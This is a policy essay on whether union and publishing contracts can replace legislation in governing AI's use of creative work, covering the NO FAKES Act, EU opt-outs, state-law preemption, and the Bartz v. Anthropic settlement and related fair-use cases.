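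These limits would not apply to a licence governed by a collective agreement that "addresses digital replicas". This exemption would let unions and employers settle their own terms, much as AB 2602 does. But neither text requires the agreement to be as protective as the law. A union with little bargaining power could accept weak replica terms, and its members would lose the ten-year limit. Congress could fix this by exempting only agreements with comparable protection.

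The bill is more useful against companies that have no contract with the actor. Suppose such a company puts a clone of the actor's voice in three training videos. The actor could claim $25,000 per video, $75,000 in total, plus legal fees. But the company is liable only if it knew that the actor had not authorised the replica, or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that honestly believed its supplier had a licence could avoid liability by removing the videos promptly after learning that the supplier did not.

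The bill would not let performers stop a developer from training a general model on their recordings, and it would not restrict synthetic performers that resemble no particular person. Performers could not transfer the right itself during their lifetime, even through bankruptcy. This would protect the right from an actor's creditors, but it would not clearly stop a bankrupt voice company from selling a licence the actor had granted it.

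SAG-AFTRA has campaigned for the bill, and its delegates spoke in favour of it at a national union convention in June 2026, according to the SAG-AFTRA magazine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of replicas.

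The removal procedure partly supports this objection. A platform that receives a valid complaint must take the material down to keep its legal protection. Someone who posted a lawful parody would need a notarised signature to contest the removal, and would then have to wait at least 14 days for the platform to restore the video. The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for a knowingly false complaint, but a parody of current events may have lost its value by the time the platform restores it.

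The bill would also stop states from adding some protections of their own. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* lists overriding future state replica laws among the bill's main features. The bill would preserve state rights of action that existed on 2 January 2025. California's two laws took effect one day earlier, which suggests that the drafters chose the date to protect them.

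### When a reservation reaches an AI developer in Europe

The European opt-out is the closest thing authors have to a right against parties outside their contracts. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns). This permission does not apply if the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the work "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

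A clause between author and publisher probably does not count as a reservation of rights by itself, because the developer has no access to the contract and its software cannot detect the clause. The directive's preamble mentions contractual agreements as a way to reserve rights, but only for works that are not publicly available online. Even there, the phrase probably refers to an agreement with the person doing the mining.

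Courts have disagreed about whether a ban on automated copying is machine-readable if it is written in ordinary English. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had copied one of his photographs while building a dataset for AI training. The photograph was on a picture agency's website, which prohibited automated copying in ordinary English. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for research, but suggested that such a ban might be machine-readable, since software can now interpret plain English. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court found no proof that software could reliably have read the ban in 2021, when LAION copied the photograph.

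A machine-readable notice can also be too narrow. DPG Media and other news publishers sued HowardsHome, a media monitoring company, after using robots.txt, a file that states what automated visitors may copy, to exclude several named AI crawlers. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome, whose crawler was not on the list.

An author who wants a reservation to work in Europe should therefore ask the publisher for more than a promise not to license the book. The contract could require the publisher to:

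- attach a machine-readable reservation to every copy and extract it puts online;
- cover all AI training and data mining, not a list of known crawlers;
- require retailers and foreign publishers to do the same.

The last term matters because a developer may copy the extract from a bookseller's website, which the original publisher does not control. No reservation can stop research organisations and libraries from mining works for scientific research, because Article 3 of the directive allows it and Article 7 makes any contract term that prevents it unenforceable. No such rule applies to Article 4, so authors and publishers can still restrict commercial mining.

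The opt-out may also matter less if a model stores a work instead of only learning from it. In a case against OpenAI in November 2025, a Munich court held that Article 4 did not cover song lyrics a model had memorised.

In November 2026, the Writers Guild of America West responded to an EU consultation on copyright and generative AI. American screenwriters rarely own their scripts, but they have an interest in the outcome because European law can affect what AI developers must pay the studios that own them.

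### European rules on fair pay

The same directive gives authors and performers some rights that their contracts may omit. Article 18 entitles them to "appropriate and proportionate" pay when they license or transfer exclusive rights. Under Article 19, the party that acquired the rights must report at least once a year on how it used the work and what it earned. Article 20 lets a creator claim more money if the agreed pay proves disproportionately low compared with later income. Contract terms that defeat the reporting and extra-pay rules are unenforceable under Article 23.

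The reporting rule could be the most useful for AI. If a publisher sold a training licence, the annual report should include the income. If the publisher doesn't have the information, the author can request it from a company that holds a sublicence, even without a contract with that company. A developer that copied the book from the web without a licence does not have to provide such a report.

Extra pay would be harder to get. Suppose a translator received a flat €4,000 for a book that earned the publisher €30,000, or 13.3% of the income. If a training licence brought in another €2,000, the translator's share would fall to 12.5%. That change would be unlikely to persuade a court that the original fee was disproportionate. A clause giving the translator half of any licensing income would provide €1,000 without the translator having to argue that the fee was disproportionate.

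The directive also defers to collective agreements, but on stricter terms than the American laws. An agreement can replace the Article 20 claim only if it provides a comparable way to adjust pay, so a European trade union cannot remove this protection merely by signing an agreement that mentions the subject.

### The British exception that authors feared

Britain left the EU without adopting the 2019 copyright directive. British law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research, and contract terms that prevent such research are unenforceable. A company that wants to copy books in Britain for commercial AI training generally needs a licence, even if the author has not reserved any rights.

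In December 2024 the government proposed to reverse that position. Its preferred option would have allowed commercial training unless rightsholders opted out. A novelist who had kept the training rights could then have lost control of them if a retailer posted an extract without the opt-out metadata. The contract would still have bound the publisher, but a developer would no longer have needed to buy those rights from the author.

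The Society of Authors and Equity opposed the change. In March 2026 the government reported that it no longer had a preferred option, and no exception for commercial training had become law by early December. The uncertainty may still reduce what developers will pay, since a company that expects an exception to let it train for free has a reason to delay buying a licence.

For performers, the problem is that no law gives them replica rights. Wiggin reported in June 2026 that Equity's Paul W Fleming wanted the American actors' terms "built on in our legislative and industrial context". The union has since pursued the industrial aim through the Pact offer and the legislative aim through November's open letter, which asked for replica rights.

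### Washington and the state laws

Federal attempts to override state AI laws threaten statutes such as AB 2602 more than they threaten union contracts. Collective agreements rest on federal labour law, so a ban on state regulation would leave SAG-AFTRA's terms in place. Non-union performers whose only protection is a state statute could lose it.

The guilds have defended states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 creative organisations, argued against the ban that month in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), addressed to Senate leaders. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

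Supporters of a federal moratorium on state AI laws tried again in the autumn through a defence bill. The Directors Guild of America's *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025) opposed any ban before Congress had enacted a comprehensive federal framework. Negotiators left the moratorium out of the bill, and SAG-AFTRA, the DGA, WGA East and other unions welcomed the decision in *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025), from the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO. They called blocking state laws before Congress acts "an invitation for lawlessness".

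That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, though a president cannot repeal a state statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override state rules. This time SAG-AFTRA supported the proposal, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’*.

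SAG-AFTRA's statement seems inconsistent with its position three months earlier, but the framework also called for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas. The union used the statement to urge Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. The risk is that Congress enacts the override without a replica law, or with one weaker than existing state laws.

SAG-AFTRA also agreed with the White House that courts should settle disputes over AI training without new legislation, but the WGA's western branch has endorsed two bills. A federal bill would make developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and California's AB 412 would require them to give copyright owners information about such use. Both would help the WGA check whether studios had reported every licence, but neither would give screenwriters a share of the income from those licences.

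The effect of a federal override would depend on which state AI laws it covers. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a three-year override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. AB 2602 would probably survive because it concerns a performer's contract with a company, not how a developer builds a model. AB 412 would be at greater risk because it concerns training data. So would the training provision that California's legislators removed from AB 2602 in 2024, if a state revived it.

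In September, Senate negotiators prepared a separate draft that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the final wording covered every state rule about AI, a company could argue that the law also displaced AB 2602. The guilds could ask for an explicit exception for laws on contracts, voice and likeness, which would have little effect on AI developers because most of them never hire performers.

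SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). The dates support his claim about speed. Actors ratified their terms on digital replicas in December 2023, and California's law on replicas took effect 13 months later. Almost three years after the ratification, Congress had still not passed a federal one.

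## Whether private contracts can replace legislation

Contracts can govern how a studio or publisher uses AI on the work of the people it signs, but they do not bind an AI developer that copied the work without signing anything. The largest recovery in any copyright suit came from such a developer, when Anthropic agreed in *Bartz v. Anthropic* to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. The claim was based on copyright law, although publishing contracts helped decide how authors and publishers shared the money.

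### The case for contracts

The argument for relying on contracts has five premises:

1. Unions and employers know the work better than legislators do.
2. They can revise their terms every few years.
3. They can write different terms for each trade.
4. They don't need a majority in a legislature.
5. Terms that large companies accept become normal for the rest of the industry.

Legal scholars call rule-making by contract "private ordering", and Hollywood has a long history of it. Catherine Fisk's *Writing for Hire* (2016) compares screenwriters with advertising writers in the mid-twentieth century. Neither group usually owned what it wrote. The screenwriters formed a union and, without needing a statute, won control over who received credit for a film. The advertising writers did not unionize, and most remained anonymous.

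Some research on AI at work also supports bargaining, though not as a replacement for law. Valerio De Stefano's *Negotiating the Algorithm* (2018) argues that workers' representatives should help govern the systems employers use to manage staff, but it also defends labour regulation. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, wrote in 2024 that the screenwriters' deal mattered for all workers. Later that year, she and her colleagues found that many of the industries most exposed to generative AI have few union members. Many of the workers who may most need bargaining therefore have little access to it.

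### How well the premises hold

Unions and employers know the work, so their contracts can cover details that few legislators would have thought of. The video game contract, for example, counts a single monster noise as a line of dialogue. But negotiators protect the people they represent. The American actors' contract lets a star decide whether a replica of their voice can be used to dub their lines into German, and the German dubbing actor who would lose the job has no say.

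Contracts have also adapted faster than some laws. SAG-AFTRA closed the gap for replicas made without a scan in less than three years, whereas California kept its 1980s exemption for films that depict dead celebrities until 2024. But the main Hollywood contracts now run until 2030. If by 2028 studios mostly license scripts to AI services that search them without training on them, the WGA would receive no notice of those licences, because its new term covers only training. It also could not reopen the contract for another two years. A clause that let the union renegotiate the AI terms every year would help, but only if the union could also strike over them.

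Some differences between the trades' contracts have more to do with bargaining power than with the work. In animation, but not in games, business records can prove that a replica is of a particular actor, although work such as voicing a monster's growl is much the same in both.

A union contract does not need new legislation, but it relies on several existing laws. Labour law requires employers to bargain, competition law lets employees agree on pay, and courts enforce arbitration awards. An author's reservation clause likewise depends on copyright law, which creates the rights that the clause reserves.

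Whether industry norms spread depends on who needs to do business with whom. Lisa Bernstein's 1992 study of the diamond trade, *Opting Out of the Legal System*, found that dealers settled disputes through their own arbitration system instead of the courts. The system worked largely because dealers who broke the rules risked their reputations among the people they needed to trade with. A studio that wants SAG-AFTRA members in its next film faces a similar risk, but a company that generates its entire cast with AI does not.

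### How Anthropic obtained its books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, which its suppliers cut up and scanned.

Anthropic also considered paying to license books for training. In spring 2024 Tom Turvey, whom it had hired to obtain books, sent "an email or two" to major publishers about this. Judge William Alsup found that Turvey might have reached agreements but "let those conversations wither".

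Three authors sued. In June 2025 Alsup ruled separately on each way Anthropic had used the books:

- Training the models was fair use, because it was "exceedingly transformative".
- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because Anthropic only replaced each paper copy with a digital one.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use.

Under this ruling, a developer can buy and scan used books, which is much cheaper than licensing them. If a used book costs $8 and scanning it costs $4, a million books would cost $12 million. Licences for a million books would cost $5 billion at the $5,000 per title that HarperCollins' AI partner reportedly paid, half of it for the author. An author can forbid the publisher to license a book for training but can't stop a shop from selling a copy. If other courts agree with Alsup, the reservation clause will still bind the publisher, but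 the right it reserves will be worth much less. Developers might then pay mainly for clean files, unpublished material or permission to show extracts.

Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said the ruling showed "that training AI on books is fair use", as Fortune (2026) reported. But other courts do not have to follow the ruling, which was one trial judge's decision. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* adds that Alsup certified the class action only for piracy, so the ruling on training applies only to the three authors who sued. The other authors in the class can still argue that training infringes their rights.

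### What the settlement paid for

The settlement covers 482,460 works and pays about $3,000 for each, before fees and costs. Rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

Legislation set the terms on which the authors could bargain. The court judged the payment partly by comparing it with the $750 statutory minimum per work, and a book qualified only if someone had registered its copyright in time.

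The Anthropic settlement compensates authors for past copying. Authors keep any claim over what Anthropic's models produce, and over anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but the settlement sets no rules for future training. Some authors asked the court for a licensing scheme or for Anthropic's models to credit their sources, and the court said these requests went beyond the settlement. A contract or a statute could impose such rules, but Anthropic has no contract with most of these authors.

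About 100 authors and publishers who had opted out of the settlement filed new suits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

### How publishing contracts divided the money

Most publishing contracts give the publisher an exclusive licence to publish the book. Copyright law therefore treats the publisher as the legal owner of the publishing right and the author as its "beneficial" owner, so both could claim a share of the Anthropic settlement. Penguin Random House told its authors that the payment would be split equally by default. The lawyers in the case proposed an optional default because they could not review every contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025).

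The table assumes a payment of exactly $3,000 per book.

| Position of the book | Author | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Trade book, contract in force, both accept the default | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| The same, with two co-authors | $750 each | $1,500 |
| Contract gives the author 75% of money recovered for infringement, and the author claims it | $2,250 | $750 |
| Rights have returned to the author, or the author self-published | $3,000 | Nothing |
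| Textbook | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Nobody registered the copyright in time | Nothing | Nothing |

The equal split reflects a common clause on sharing the proceeds of copyright suits. An author who had reserved all AI training rights would probably have received no more, because the settlement concerned pirated copies of the book and the publisher held the right to make copies. Authors negotiating a contract should therefore check the clause on lawsuits as well as the one on AI.

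Some authors whose books did not qualify may also have a claim for breach of contract if their publisher promised to register the copyright, as many do, and failed to do so. The Authors Guild reports that Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for this failure and hopes other publishers will do the same.

Many authors resented the equal split with publishers. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles in the settlement, and Writer Beware estimated Bloomsbury's share at about $21 million before fees and costs. The authors' complaint is reasonable, since each has a few books at most in the settlement and the publisher has thousands. A publisher could answer, though, that Anthropic infringed its rights too, and that half is far more than an author's usual royalty on a sale.

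The first payments, due in the week of 23 November 2026, were to cover about 70% of the award, or $2,203.56 per work. An author on the default split would receive $1,101.78. If an author and publisher cannot agree on their shares, a court-appointed special master decides, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

### The cases still to be decided

The most important pending case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and the New York Times. The companies say their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers say the companies copied the works without a licence and used them to build products that compete with the originals (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Both sides have asked Stein to rule without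 a trial.

| Case | Works | Ruling or latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Books | Training was fair use; the piracy claims settled |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Books | The judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the authors had too little evidence of market harm |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* | Legal summaries, used to build a rival search tool | The trial judge rejected fair use in February 2025; Ross appealed |
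| *In re OpenAI* | Books and news | Written arguments complete by 24 November 2026; no hearing date yet |
| *Concord v. Anthropic* | Song lyrics | Authors' and publishers' groups backed the music publishers in March 2026 |
| *In re Mosaic LLM* | Books | The court listed a hearing on summary judgment for 30 October 2026 |

*Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026) describes the New York timetable. The brief in *Concord*, announced in STM's *Book, news, and journal publishers join with authors in amicus brief* (2026), put the Guild on the same side as the publishers, even though many authors resented sharing the Anthropic settlement with them. In *Mosaic*, EFF and Chamber of Progress (2026) supported the AI developers.

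In September 2026 the US government backed OpenAI in the New York Times copyright case, arguing in a brief that a misunderstanding of fair use would "thwart such creative and scientific progress" as AI makes possible (United States, 2026). Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that a judge does not have to follow such a brief. But it left SAG-AFTRA in an awkward position, because the union had agreed with the White House in March that courts should settle disputes over AI training, and six months later the administration asked a court to settle one in OpenAI's favour.

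According to the WGA, its two branches joined SAG-AFTRA, the DGA and the American Federation of Musicians in a brief filed on 29 October in support of the New York Times. In it, the unions accuse OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). The next day, the WGA branches joined the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others in a second brief, on what the case would mean for other rightsholders.

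Screenwriters can only support lawsuits that others bring, because the studios own their scripts. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven studios, asking them to act against developers that had copied those scripts. The WGA wanted the studios to "come off the sidelines", according to Written By. The AI terms of the WGA's contract do not oblige the studios to sue. If a studio sued and recovered $3,000 for a script, those terms would not guarantee the writer a share, whereas a novelist could expect half of that sum.

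### Licences as evidence in court

Training licences may influence the fair use rulings, which will affect what the licences are worth. When judges decide whether a use is fair, they consider whether it harms the market for the work. If publishers already sell training licences, they can argue that unlicensed training reduces their sales.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Judge Stein that "robust licensing markets" for training exist. The law professor Matthew Sag disagrees. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) argues that a licence bought to get access to material or to avoid a lawsuit does not prove that a wider market exists. It also calls licensing "at internet scale" impossible.

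Both arguments have some force because they fit different kinds of material. A developer can license a publisher's list of 10,000 books in one negotiation, and a collective licence could cover many more. Nobody could negotiate with the owners of a billion web pages. The reasoning may also be circular, since developers have less reason to buy licences if courts allow them to train without them.

Sag also argues that individual copyrights are a poor fit for "market dilution", the harm authors suffer when AI-generated books flood the market. If courts accept this, authors could lose sales to AI-written books without having a copyright claim. They would then need legislation, because no contract with their own publisher can limit what others publish.

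### People and companies outside the contracts

| Left out | How far a better contract could help |
|---|---|
| A developer that copied a pirated book | Not at all, unless the developer later wants something from the author |
| A freelance voice actor | Only if the client accepts a rider |
| A studio that generates its whole cast | Very little, because it does not need the union's members |
| A foreign production with local actors | Only through an agreement in that country |
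| An author with a 2015 contract | Fully as regards the publisher, if it signs an amendment |
| Readers and viewers | Indirectly, if the union or author happens to want the same thing |

Unions might try to reach AI-only studios through the companies that distribute their films. A streaming service could promise SAG-AFTRA not to buy films with synthetic leads from companies that haven't signed the union's contract. But US labour law restricts agreements in which an employer promises a union that it will stop doing business with another company, so the promise could be illegal. A legislature could regulate AI-only studios directly.

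Audiences can benefit from contracts they have no part in. Politico's readers gained when the journalists' union forced the company to withdraw two error-prone AI tools. But the union could just as easily have accepted higher pay in return for leaving the tools in place, and readers would have had no say.

The interests of people outside a contract can conflict with those of the people who sign it. If an author refuses AI narration and no publisher will pay a human narrator, a blind reader gets no commercial audiobook. US copyright law lets certain organisations make accessible copies without the author's permission. Legislators created that right for readers, who had nothing to offer in a negotiation with publishers.

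### Flexibility, incumbents and useful tools

Employers argue that nobody can write sensible rules for uses of AI that hardly exist yet. The studios gave this reason for refusing to price training licences, and an executive at a large US publisher gave a similar reason for leaving AI out of its contracts. The actors' experience partly supports this argument. Their 2023 contract was based on the assumption that making a replica would require a scan, and it was soon out of date. But the mistaken assumption also left actors unprotected, which is a reason to write broader rules.

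Rules may also discourage companies from experimenting. Jackson Lewis advises employers to consider how each decision to introduce AI could affect future bargaining. A studio that tries a tool on one film might face a demand to restrict it on every film, even if the trial helped the crew. Regular meetings with the union reduce this risk because the studio can discuss a trial before either side takes a firm position.

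Cost is a stronger objection. Suppose a signatory pays the $5,132 minimum for each of 100 small parts that an AI-only studio can generate for $1,000 each. The signatory spends $413,200 more than the studio. If audiences don't mind, films with human actors will lose business to films without them, and the union terms will cover a shrinking share of the work. This gives companies that have signed union contracts a reason to support legislation that binds their competitors too.

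Critics can also object that AI clauses protect people who already have careers. Only existing members vote on a union contract, so someone who might have made a first film with generated actors has no vote. A director with $50,000 who wants one union actor and a generated crowd may have to follow terms that the unions negotiated with the largest studios, although low-budget agreements can relax those terms.

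This objection is most convincing against outright bans, such as the French translators' clause, which could leave a book with no translation. It is less convincing against rules on consent and pay. The rule that an AI draft can't reduce the minimum fee helps a first-time screenwriter as much as a famous one, and probably more, because the famous writer could have negotiated a higher fee anyway.

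### Substitute, stopgap, trial or complement

The Motion Picture Association came closest to treating contracts as a substitute for legislation when it objected that California's replica bill would legislate "a subject of collective bargaining". That position is reasonable for a unionised studio film, where both sides have experienced negotiators, the terms cover the whole cast, and the union can take a breach to arbitration. Collective bargaining does not protect a voice actor who records a training video without a union contract.

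The unions also seek legislation. SAG-AFTRA campaigns for a federal digital replica law while enforcing the replica terms in its own contracts, and the WGA supports bills that would make developers disclose their training data. Both treat contracts at least partly as a stopgap until legislators act. That stopgap could last too long, because legislators who see that famous actors already have protection may feel less pressure to help everyone else.

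Others see contracts as a trial of rules that legislators can later adopt. California, for example, borrowed the "reasonably specific" test from the actors' contract. But a trial is useful only if people can see the results, and California adopted the test before any published ruling had shown how it worked.

Under the fourth view, legislation should set a minimum for everyone and contracts should add to it, as already happens with wages. The US minimum wage protects workers without a union, while SAG-AFTRA negotiates rates many times higher. A law on AI could require consent for every replica and leave unions to bargain over payment, synthetic performers and terms specific to each trade. This would help freelance voice actors without making Congress settle details such as how many lines of game dialogue equal a session.

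Supporters of this approach disagree about whether a union may accept less than the legal minimum. Suppose the law limited replica licences to ten years and a studio offered actors double pay for fifteen. A union might reasonably think its members would prefer the money. A law that exempted only union agreements with comparable protection could allow that deal, but someone would have to decide whether double pay makes up for the extra five years.
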